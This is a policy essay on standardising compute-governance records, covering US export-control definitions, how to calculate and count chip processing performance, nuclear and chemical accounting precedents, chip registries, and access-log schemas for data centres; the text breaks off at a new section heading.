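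In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) find that vagueness about the law makes a firm worse off if larger breaches attract more enforcement or higher penalties, because the firm is punished more for being far over the line but isn't rewarded for being well within it. Not knowing how many inspectors an agency will have doesn't hurt firms on average. A definition can reduce the vagueness that does hurt them.

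More surprisingly, Baker and Raskolnikov find that risk-neutral firms gain from legal uncertainty if they act only with a cautious regulator's advance approval. A seller that must obtain a licence for every shipment to an Indonesian company may therefore care less about precise definitions than one that ships first and reports afterwards. Baker and Raskolnikov also use their model to explain why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. Firm A would accept that trade and be no worse off, but Firm B, which faces a flat penalty, would not.

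### Who should settle a definition, and when

Somebody has to work out what "held" means. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or agency sets afterwards, when it judges what people did. A regulator that chooses a rule does the research once, whereas under a standard every firm has to do its own research and the agency still has to decide the question later.

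The choice therefore depends partly on how many firms face the question. Suppose defining "held" would cost an agency $200,000, including a public consultation, and a legal opinion costs each firm $10,000. The definition pays for itself once 20 firms need an answer. BIS's 2024 proposal for quarterly notices would have had at most 15 filers, so on these invented figures their legal opinions would have cost at most $150,000, less than the definition.

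Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, describes precision as how finely the law distinguishes one sort of behaviour from another. This is separate from whether the law is set in advance. Officials can fix a definition in advance and still keep it crude, for example "every chip on the premises at midnight UTC on 30 June". A chip report could have a single status, "installed", or separate ones for chips that are running, idle, broken and awaiting resale. Each distinction gives the regulator more information and every filer another decision to make.

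A sensible template would settle the questions that come up at nearly every site, such as how to report tenants' chips and broken chips, and what unit to count in. A helpline could handle rare cases, such as chips that a court has frozen in a bankruptcy.

Definitions made in advance also go out of date, and BIS has changed its thresholds often. Under its January 2025 rule, a customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 it told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and in November 2026 it chose a threshold of 12 million TPP of access for restricted companies, as National Law Review (2026) recounts. These thresholds measure different things, so a firm that had built its records around any one of them would have had to rebuild them within two years.

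### The doubts in the November 2026 rule

Sellers have few doubts about what to include in the monthly report on shipments to five countries, because BIS fixed the fields, which National Law Review lists in full. Instructions could settle most of the remaining doubts, such as whether the transaction date means the day of sale or the day of shipment. The date determines which month's report the transaction belongs in.

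Compliance is more uncertain in the rest of the rule, where companies must decide whether they need a licence at all. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "remote access" or specifically define "significant". The vagueness of "significant" matters most to data centres that already serve restricted companies and face the February 2027 licensing deadline.

It is also the easier of the two doubts to remove. WilmerHale think that by "significant volume" BIS means the 12 million TPP limit, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats the two as the same. A&O Shearman more cautiously expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP, which leaves open whether it also includes smaller amounts. A data centre operator that provides a Chinese customer with 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP, still has to guess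 whether that volume is significant. BIS could remove the doubt by printing the threshold on the licence application, but it would also need to make sure that the form agreed with the regulation.

WilmerHale also points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition from which these licences would exempt anyone. No application form can fix this, because a data centre operator could complete it correctly and still not know which law it would be breaking without a licence.

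"Remote access" has a clear enough core meaning, which WilmerHale take to be using the chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology. The term is less clear when a customer supplies models to restricted companies. Suppose such a customer trained a model on 5,000 chips and runs it for a Chinese company on 200. The operator needs to know whether to count 5,000 chips, 200 or some share of them. A form could include a counting rule, such as the largest number of chips allotted to the work during the month. But BIS or a court has to decide whether sending questions to a finished model legally counts as "access" to computing power.

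BIS did define "linked data centers", whose capacity operators must add together. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the rule's definition as sites connected so as to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". An operator whose two sites only copy data to each other for backup can understand this definition and still not know whether the sites are linked, which is the uncertainty about applying law to facts that Muchmore describes. A form could ask operators which of the three functions their sites share, and BIS could use the answers to publish worked examples. Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points on which companies should consider commenting.

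A common form could help a lot with evidence. Jones Day notes that the "knowledge" that obliges a seller to get a licence includes awareness of a high probability. A seller therefore needs good records of the data centre's customer checks. One questionnaire accepted by every server maker would spare data centres some work. But it would settle what counts as "sufficient information" only if BIS promised that a seller with a complete questionnaire, and no reason to doubt it, had done enough. That promise would also show dishonest customers exactly which answers to give.

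A reporting format cannot remove uncertainty about past conduct. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its export rules, according to Legal 500. Companies that relied on that advice may have broken the 50% limit, which BIS now dates back to 2023. BIS has said that those in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to Holland & Knight. Disclosure can reduce the penalty. Exyte, a German engineering company, reported itself in a different export case and settled for $1.5 million in January 2026, when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. But a data centre operator that discloses may be confessing to something that a court would later find lawful.

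Companies may also wonder whose interpretation of the rule will prevail. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS can write to individual companies to tell them they need a licence for particular shipments. Such a letter removes all doubt about coverage, but only for the company that receives it.

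### The case for a common format in five premises

It is a long way from "a template would help this operator with this column" to "governments should require the same template from everyone". The argument needs five premises:

1. Regulators can define the records alike for all firms. A line for 72 installed chips has to mean the same thing from a cloud company that owns its building as from a landlord with 40 tenants.
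2. The filed data will be accurate. Firms have to know the answers and give them honestly, or the regulator has to be able to catch those that don't.
3. The savings exceed the costs. Firms A and B gain from a template, but a firm with one site, one owner and no doubts may only gain a new form to fill in.
4. Governments and firms can hold the data safely. A file showing where every large cluster is and how its owner guards it would be useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service.
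5. Authorities will accept one format. If Washington, Brussels and Kuala Lumpur each require their own template, a firm may understand all three perfectly and still do the work three times.

Some failures would weaken the case for a standard format more than others. If authorities refuse to share a format, each can still make its own demands clearer. If a format is too expensive for small firms, authorities could exempt them, though some chips would then be missing from the reports. Inaccurate data would be worse, because officials may trust neat, matching reports more than the untidy ones they replaced. Without common definitions, there is nothing to standardise. It should be possible to write a definition of "one chip, installed, in this building" that works for everyone, but this may not be possible for "adequately guarded".

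## Accelerator inventories: what to count and how to check it

An inventory should be the easiest of the three records to define, since an accelerator is a physical object with a serial number. The definition still has to account for large differences in computing power between accelerators, and specify whether to count chips that a firm owns but that are uninstalled, broken or in use by a tenant.

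A regulator that only counted chips would treat Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, as equal to its H200. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) puts total processing performance (TPP) at about 2,400 for the H20 and about 15,800 for the H200, so 1,000 H20s have less computing power than 160 H200s.

### How to calculate TPP

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. TPP depends on how many of these steps a chip can perform per second and on the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it multiplies:

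TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The fastest version of the H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. With the 64-bit numbers that scientists use in simulations, the result is only about 4,300. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the October 2023 export rules that a company must do the calculation for every bit length and use the highest result. Two companies with the same chip should therefore report the same figure, whatever they use it for.

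Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so the 758th takes a data centre over the US limit of 12 million TPP for restricted companies. The same number applies to the H200, which has the same TPP according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. For the H20, the limit is about 5,000 chips.

A clerk can easily put the wrong speed into the formula. Some manufacturers advertise "sparse" speeds, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros, while others give "dense" speeds, as Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains. TPP uses the dense speed. Nvidia's headline 8-bit figure for the H100 is the sparse speed, which is twice the dense one, so a clerk who copied it would get a TPP of 31,664 and conclude that 379 chips exceeded the limit.

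Nvidia also sold the H100 as a slower plug-in card with a TPP of about 12,100, and it takes 992 of those to exceed the limit. An inventory that lists only "H100, quantity 800" could therefore be above or below the limit, depending on the version.

Circuit boards can also lead to overcounting. According to CSET, companies must calculate TPP at the highest level of integration up to the circuit board, so that a designer can't escape the rules by spreading a powerful processor over several weak chips. A board of eight chips as fast as the H100 has a TPP of 126,656. If a seller enters that figure but gives the quantity as eight, counting chips instead of boards, the regulator will overestimate the shipment by a factor of eight. The form should state whether "quantity" means boards or chips, and it could multiply the two entries and show the seller the total as a check.

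### A threshold without a bit length

In its 2024 Federal Register proposal for quarterly notices, BIS set the threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second but described these only as "e.g., integer or floating-point operations", without specifying a bit length. A company would therefore have reached the threshold with half as many H100s if it counted 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones.

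The gap is wider for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 also handles 4-bit numbers, at twice its 8-bit speed. A company would need about 44,000 B200s to cross the threshold at 16 bits, 22,000 at 8 bits and 11,000 at 4 bits. The possible counts differed by a factor of two when BIS wrote the proposal, and would have differed by a factor of four within one generation of chips. If BIS had set the threshold at 1.6 billion TPP, the equivalent of 10^20 operations at 16 bits, every company would have reached the same answer.

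A company also had to work out which machines formed a cluster. BIS's proposal counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. If hall A has a fast link to hall B, and hall B has one to hall C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. The executive order had set the threshold at 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would have counted under the order but not under the proposal.

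Finally, the executive order covered companies that "possess" a large cluster, while BIS's draft covered those "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Because the draft referred to obtaining a cluster rather than having one, a company that had finished its cluster a year earlier could have argued that it had nothing to report, even though the order covered it.

### One purchase and four honest answers

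Even with a perfect unit, a company has to know which chips to include. Suppose it buys 1,000 H100s, leaves 100 in their crates and installs the other 900, of which 60 have failed. A tenant runs 300 of the 840 that work, and the company runs the remaining 540.

| What the form asks for | Chips | TPP | What an official can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Compare it with the seller's records |
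| Chips installed | 900 | 14,248,800 | Compare it with the racks |
| Chips working | 840 | 13,298,880 | Estimate what the site can do now |
| Working chips run by the owner | 540 | 8,549,280 | Estimate what the owner itself can do now |

The company could defend any of these as the number of chips it "has". If a regulator required a report from every company with more than 12 million TPP, this company would have to file under the first three definitions but not the fourth.

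The regulator can ask for four quantities that don't overlap: 540 working chips run by the owner, 300 working chips run by tenants, 60 failed chips and 100 chips in storage. Officials can then combine these to get whichever total they need. This takes the company little extra work, since it has to know all four to calculate any of the totals reliably.

The form still needs to define when a chip counts as "failed". Large data centres always have some chips out of service, and many of them work again within an hour after a restart. If "failed" means "not responding at midnight", these brief outages will make the count fluctuate between reports. A rule such as "out of service for at least seven days before the count" would produce a steadier figure. The exact number of days matters less than having everyone use the same one.

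### Serial numbers, repairs and resale

Totals can match even when the chips have changed. If the company in the example sold 40 H100s to an unknown buyer and bought 40 used ones to replace them, it would still have 1,000. A list of serial numbers would show that 40 had left and 40 had arrived.

The form has to specify which serial number to report, because a server, the board inside it and each accelerator on the board may all have their own. A technician can move a board to another server in an afternoon, so it's best to identify each accelerator by its own serial number and record the server and rack as its location.

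Repairs complicate the inventory because a manufacturer that receives a faulty chip under warranty will often send back a different one. The company then has the same number of chips, but one serial number has disappeared and a new one has appeared without a purchase. Unless the form links the two events, the replacement will look like an undeclared chip and the original like a missing one. A chip may also be in transit on the day of the count, so that neither the owner nor the repair centre has it. The simplest rule is for the owner to keep the chip on the list, marked "away for repair", until the replacement arrives.

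When a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer should both report its serial number and the same transfer date. Otherwise both may list it, or neither. Scrapped chips should also stay in the records, so that if a refurbisher recovers and sells one, an official can see that its serial number has reappeared and ask how that happened.

The word "chip" is becoming less clear because some processors now contain more than one die, or piece of silicon. MUFG's comparison lists one die in the H200 but two in the newer B300. In 2025, Nvidia announced a rack with 72 processor packages, each containing two dies, and named it NVL144 because it was counting dies. A firm that relied on the rack's name would report twice as many chips as a firm that counted packages.

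TPP also changes along the supply chain. According to CSET, one die in a package of several has a lower TPP than the whole package. A die packaged alone may have a higher TPP before packaging than after, because manufacturers often disable part of a chip during testing. The TPP that leaves a chip factory in a month will therefore not equal the TPP that later leaves the packaging plant, even if nothing has been lost or stolen. A regulator comparing the factory's output with the packaging plant's should count dies.

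### When a new chip outdates the measure

BIS's first rule on AI chips, from October 2022, used both processing power and the speed at which chips could exchange data with each other as criteria. Nvidia then legally designed chips for China with slower connections. One was the H800, a slightly modified H100, which was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked its sale, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the criteria, kept TPP, and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres.

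Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly. IFP points out that the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but has more memory of a more advanced type and is better at running models.

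The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since added memory bandwidth to its criteria. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip may reach some memory through its connections to other chips. BIS tells applicants to leave that bandwidth out of the memory figure if they have already included it in the connection figure. They must count all other memory bandwidth, wherever the memory is.

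More changes of this kind are likely. IFP forecast that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink America's advantage in AI computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range depends partly on how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers, which the H200 was not built to handle. A chip's peak 4-bit rating will be a good guide to its usefulness if developers adopt them widely, but it will overstate the usefulness of newer chips if they don't.

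Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to pause large training runs. They consider measures that include memory and connection speeds, but find them too complex and variable to trigger a legal duty and would use them only in secondary checks. That seems right for a threshold, which a company has to be able to apply without an engineer, but it's a poor reason to leave memory and connection speeds out of an inventory.

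The easiest way to prepare for a change in the performance measure is to record the exact part number of each chip and have the regulator keep a public table of specifications. Officials can then update the table and recalculate every old inventory. If companies had reported only their total TPP, officials would have to ask all of them to count again. The table would also need checking. BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the performance of each shipment. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses from each batch.

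### How nuclear inspectors close the books

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the international regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents for governing chips. Both rely on declarations but check them in very different ways.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under its standard agreement, a country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. It then files three kinds of report:

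- An *inventory change report* lists receipts, shipments and other changes. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.
- A *physical inventory listing* sets out, batch by batch, what the operator found when it stopped and measured everything.
- A *material balance report* compares the two. It is due, with the listing, within 30 days of the physical inventory.

The comparison uses one equation:

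material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. It should have 510 kg, but the operator measures 508.5 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, a typing error, plutonium stuck in the pipes, or measurement error, because nobody can measure plutonium in a tank of acid exactly. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.5 kg in either direction about 13% of the time, but would almost never produce a gap of 5 kg.

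A small gap doesn't rule out theft, since a thief could take a little each year and stay within the measurement error. This is a serious problem at large plants. The IAEA's benchmark for measurement error in plutonium at a reprocessing plant is about 1%. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. In 2003, Japan acknowledged that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg short after about 25 years of operation. Officials blamed plutonium in the waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much had arrived in the spent fuel. The accounts showed the shortfall, but it took a separate investigation to explain it. For this reason the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and its own measurements.

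### Why chemical exporters and importers disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals with ordinary commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes and an ingredient of mustard gas. Each year, member countries declare their imports and exports of such chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW should therefore receive two declarations of each trade, one from the exporting country and one from the importing country.

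The exporter's and importer's figures often differ. The OPCW looks only for differences above the treaty's declaration threshold for the chemical, which is one tonne for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for less sensitive chemicals such as phosgene. If country A declares that it exported 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol to country B, and B declares imports of 55 tonnes from A, somebody has to find out what happened to the other 45 tonnes.

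When two countries' declarations of a chemical shipment don't match, the cause is usually mundane. A ship may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries declare its cargo in different years. One government may collect its figures from companies and the other from customs officers. The exporter may name the country of the trader who bought the chemical, even though the chemical goes somewhere else. One country may think it doesn't have to declare the chemical because the mixture containing it is so dilute. Some importers don't know the rules apply to them.

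In 2008 the member countries agreed that, for these declarations, importing and exporting meant physically moving a chemical across a border, excluding goods in transit. On paper, this resolved the mismatches caused by traders and stopovers. Others continued because governments can't declare imports they never hear about, and a shipment that leaves on 30 December can be declared in different years by the two countries. When many honest declarations disagree, it is also harder to spot a dishonest one.

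### What carries over to chips

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium, because a careful count of 1,000 chips has no measurement error. The closer nuclear comparison is a power reactor, where the operator counts sealed, individually numbered fuel assemblies. Every assembly should be accounted for, and even one missing assembly requires an explanation. The same standard would be reasonable for chips.

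The three nuclear reports also have equivalents for chips: a monthly list of arrivals and departures, a periodic list of serial numbers, and a comparison of the two. With serial numbers, the comparison can show which chips are missing as well as how many. Suppose a company expects 1,135 chips and finds 1,131. The serial numbers might show that two of the missing four are away for repair and a third is on the racks under a replacement number. The company then has to look for one chip with a known number, and the manufacturer can watch for it in case somebody sends it in for service.

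The chemical trade is the better guide to where the errors will come from, because chips, like chemicals, cross borders at the end of the year, pass through traders and free ports, and go to customers who have never heard of the reporting rule. BIS's new monthly reports are due almost as soon as the month ends, so if a server leaves California on 30 November and reaches Malaysia on 4 December, the seller will record it in November and the buyer in December. Serial numbers would solve this, because officials could match the two entries whatever their dates. Officials can't match liquid chemicals this way once importers have mixed a delivery with last month's in the same tank.

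Nuclear inspectors also agree on how much missing material is dangerous, but there is no such agreement about chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a TPP of about 253,000. The American limit on remote access is 47 times as high, and BIS's 2024 threshold for clusters was thousands of times as high.

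These numbers determine how accurate an inventory has to be. A cloud company with 500,000 chips and an error rate of 0.1% would have 500 chips that it couldn't account for. That could be accurate enough for export controls, since 500 is below the 758 chips that concern BIS. It would not be accurate enough for a treaty on superintelligence, because 500 chips could supply 29 of the smallest clusters that Scher and colleagues want to prevent, which have 17 chips each.

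### Proposals for a chip registry

A registry would be a shared record of individual chips, with an entry that begins when a factory makes the chip and ends when somebody destroys it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global one, along with a "chain of custody" that records each change of hands. One entry might look like this (the example is invented):

> Chip 16509-44172 | H100, server version | made 3 May 2024 | sold to Firm A, 2 June 2024 | installed at site JKT-1, 20 July 2024 | sold to Firm B, 9 March 2026, buyer has confirmed

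If a chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer confirms that it has arrived, the seller has a reason to press the buyer for confirmation. A registry with this rule would expose mismatches within days, whereas the OPCW has to sort them out months after a shipment.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips rather than search for secret data centres. They think that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run across many sites. By contrast, only a few companies make advanced chips. Officials would first establish where each chip is, either from companies' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep track of it.

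Companies have already sold millions of chips, so a registry that covered only new ones would take years to become useful. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips through mandatory reports, sales records, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They assume that the United States and China would jointly lead the effort. A registry for export controls could begin with only the largest owners, since five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power.

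Tracking chips from the factory also has security weaknesses. According to *The H20 Problem*, the American government learned that Huawei had bought more than two million advanced dies through shell companies. The manufacturer, TSMC, could have reported the number of dies correctly and still named the wrong customer. CSET adds that chip factories can't work out TPP from the design files customers send them, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. A registry would need reliable company identifiers as much as reliable serial numbers. It would also need protection, because it would show where the world's most valuable computers are.

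### What a declaration cannot show by itself

A company can hide 200 chips by leaving them off its inventory. The rest of the inventory will be accurate, with genuine serial numbers and totals that add up, so an official can find the omission only by comparing it with another record, such as sellers' reports of what they shipped to the company. The comparison works if the sellers' reports include serial numbers, or at least complete quantities, but it fails if the company bought the chips second-hand from someone who also reported nothing.

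The opposite lie, claiming to have chips that have gone elsewhere, is easier to catch by visiting. Suppose a company lists 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 60. If an inspector asks to see 50 chips, chosen at random by serial number, there is only about a 4% chance that none of the missing 60 will be among them. If the company has sold just five, the inspector will miss them all about 77% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find large diversions but is likely to miss small ones. The company must not know in advance which serial numbers the inspector will choose.

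Chips might eventually report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could confirm, without an inspector's visit, that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a thief who extracted the key could make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't.

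Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check how much computing a company has used to train AI.

Electricity meters already provide one outside source of evidence, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their power use along with their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Ansari considers power monitoring usable today for coarse detection, but warns that it can't by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. It also isn't precise enough to audit an inventory. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 840 working chips in the earlier example would need roughly a megawatt at full load. An undeclared second hall of the same size would double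 the power use, but another 60 chips would add only about 7%, which is less than power use might fall in a quiet week.

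## Access logs: what to record and what to send to a regulator

Access logs show who has been using the chips, which an inspector can't learn by counting them. People use the term for several different records. A *door log* records who entered a building or server room. An *administrator log* records what the people who run the machines did on them, such as changing a password or copying a model's files. A *usage log* records which customers rented computing power, how much they rented and when.

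A regulator that asks for "access logs" without saying which kind could receive any of these. INF Tech, the Shanghai startup with chips in Jakarta, could use those chips every day for a year without any of its engineers appearing in the door log. An employee who uses a laptop at home to copy a model's weights will appear only in the administrator log.

### The minimum fields and who can fill them in

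| Log | Minimum fields | Who can fill them in |
|---|---|---|
| Door log | Person, employer, escort (if any), door, time in, time out | The building's operator, or the tenant if its hall has a separate lock |
| Administrator log | Person, account, machine or file, action, amount of data moved, result, time | Whoever manages the machines, usually the chip owner or cloud provider |
| Usage log | Direct customer, customer's ultimate parent, contract number, site, type and number of chips, start, end | The cloud provider, for its own customers only |

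The escort field is easy to leave out. Under the 2025 BIS guidelines, an approved data centre had to vet anyone who could enter without an escort. This meant checking sanctions lists and looking for past work for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If the log didn't record whether visitors were escorted, an assessor could see that an unvetted electrician had entered but not whether this broke the rules.

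The amount of data transferred matters because someone can steal a model slowly, and a log that listed only logins would show nothing unusual. BIS wanted companies to monitor how fast data left through every interface that gave access to a powerful model's weights. It set tighter conditions for any interface through which someone could copy the weights out within six months. Copying one terabyte of weights in six months would take a transfer rate of about 63 kilobytes per second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband connection.

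Administrator logs also need to identify the person using each account. If five engineers share an "admin" account, an investigator can see from the log that the account copied a file, but not which engineer was using it.

The usage log has no field for what the customer computed, because a cloud provider often can't see this and BIS's limit of 12 million TPP for restricted companies depends mainly on how much computing power they can use.

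### Why a landlord cannot name the final user

Suppose a landlord in Malaysia leases a hall to Firm A, which owns 1,000 chips. Firm A rents the chips to Firm B, a reseller. Firm B rents 600 of them to Firm C, which trains a model for Firm D.

The landlord knows from the lease that Firm A occupies the hall. It can see A's technicians at the door, A's electricity use and the volume of A's network traffic, which is usually encrypted. But the customer accounts are in A's software on A's machines, and the landlord has no login. Firm A can't name the final user either, because its accounts identify only Firm B.

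Contracts can also prevent disclosure. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had not previously had to disclose their customers and had mostly signed confidentiality agreements with them. Tan wants the authorities to first set up a secure and confidential way of reporting.

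A regulator that demanded the final user's name from the landlord would get a blank or a guess. It would do better to ask each firm for its direct customer and a contract number that both parties report. An official could then connect the landlord to A, A to B, and B to C without the landlord having to learn who C was. The method fails if one firm in the chain doesn't report, which is likely if B is in a country without such a rule.

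### How a common log schema works

Computers already produce logs automatically, but different systems describe the same kind of event in different ways. Windows records a successful login as event 4624, while a Linux server may write "Accepted password for" followed by the user's name. A log schema is a shared vocabulary that software can translate both entries into.

A widely used public one is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). It sorts events into categories, classes and activities. Logins belong to category 3, which is identity and access management, and to class 3002, which is authentication. Logging on is activity 1 and logging off is activity 2. Query, a security software company, gives the formula for the event's type code:

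type code = class number × 100 + activity number

A login therefore has the code 300201 (3002 × 100 + 1) whichever system it came from, so an analyst can find every login at a site with one search.

Field names come from a common dictionary. According to documentation from Tenzir, a company that makes security data software, a field generally has the same meaning wherever it appears. Some fields are compulsory. HexDocs' *OCSF.Events.Authentication* describes a programming tool for writing these events that returns an error if a login has no user, which catches the omission before anyone files a report. Another field gives the offset from UTC, which lets an investigator put events from Jakarta and California in the right order.

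In OCSF, information that doesn't fit any other field goes into one called "unmapped". This preserves the information, but firms may record it there in different ways. If one provider records the number of chips as "gpu_count" and another as "nodes", a regulator still lacks a common format. OCSF allows users to add extensions, and a development version described in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* includes a set of fields for AI models and agents. A chip regulator would probably need its own extension for TPP, chip type and ultimate parent.

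There is also more than one common schema. Microsoft has its own for logins, with different mandatory fields. A regulator should copy its practice of storing the original term beside the standardised one, so that an investigator can check the translation.

NIST, the US standards agency, leaves more to each organisation. Its catalogue of security controls, which BIS's guidelines relied on, includes AU-3, which requires a log entry to establish what type of event happened, when and where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. NIST doesn't prescribe field names or a file type. Its general guide to managing logs dates from 2006, and a draft revision from 2023 deals with planning rather than formats. A data centre could satisfy AU-3 with OCSF, Microsoft's schema or a plain text file. That's adequate for an assessor who visits one site, but an official who wanted to combine logs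 from 50 sites would have to convert them to a common format first.

### The EU AI Act's logs cover something else

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act covers logs of how an AI system operates, not of who can use the chips. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the appliedAI Institute, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially. They must also help the developer and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

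Under Article 19, developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A hiring system's log might record that version 3 of the software rejected an application at 10:04 and that a manager overruled it at 10:20. An official could use this log to investigate unfair hiring, but it probably wouldn't show whose chips ran the software or which country they were in.

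Two unfinished standards will specify the details. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, signs of attack and human interventions. National standards bodies voted on it between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already lists the international text as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but the European version as a final draft.

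The companion European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for consultation on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It is meant to connect the technical work to the law. If the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Chip sellers have no such assurance about the customer information that BIS expects them to hold.

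CEN's draft also sensibly requires that, if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs be kept long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace it to its cause. Investigators may take years to discover that a restricted company used a data centre through intermediaries, so six months would be far too short for usage logs. BIS's guidelines required five years.

### Laboratory records that stay on site

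American laboratories that work with "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as Ebola virus and ricin, must keep an inventory and an access log. The main rule, 42 CFR 73.17 (published online in the government's eCFR), requires them to record the names of everyone who enters an area containing these materials and of any escort, along with the date and time. When somebody takes a toxin out of storage, the laboratory must also record who took it, when, how much, and who put it back. The Department of Agriculture has a counterpart rule with nearly the same wording.

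The inventory and the door log can corroborate each other. If a researcher removed a toxin on 3 March, the door log should show that the researcher entered that day. A data centre could check repairs the same way, since its door log should show a technician's visit on the day a chip changed racks.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to explain any discrepancy in writing, control access to their records, have a way to verify that the records are authentic, keep them for three years and produce them promptly on request. Inspectors mark each requirement "yes", "no" or "N/A" on the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Records*. A completed checklist counts as sensitive information.

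According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, when required information is in laboratory notebooks or staff health records, inspectors review only the relevant portions. This protects unrelated research and private medical details that would be exposed if laboratories had to send in whole documents.

Laboratories must get approval before they send a select agent to another institution, and they must report thefts, losses and releases without waiting for an inspection. Records of routine access stay on site.

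The system suits a programme that oversees only a few hundred laboratories, because an inspector who reads one laboratory's door log at a time can cope with an unfamiliar layout. But nobody can search all the laboratories' entries for one person, and a suspicious pattern may go unnoticed until the next visit. That weakness would matter more if a regulator had to track a cloud customer who rents from several providers.

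### A database of every order on the stock market

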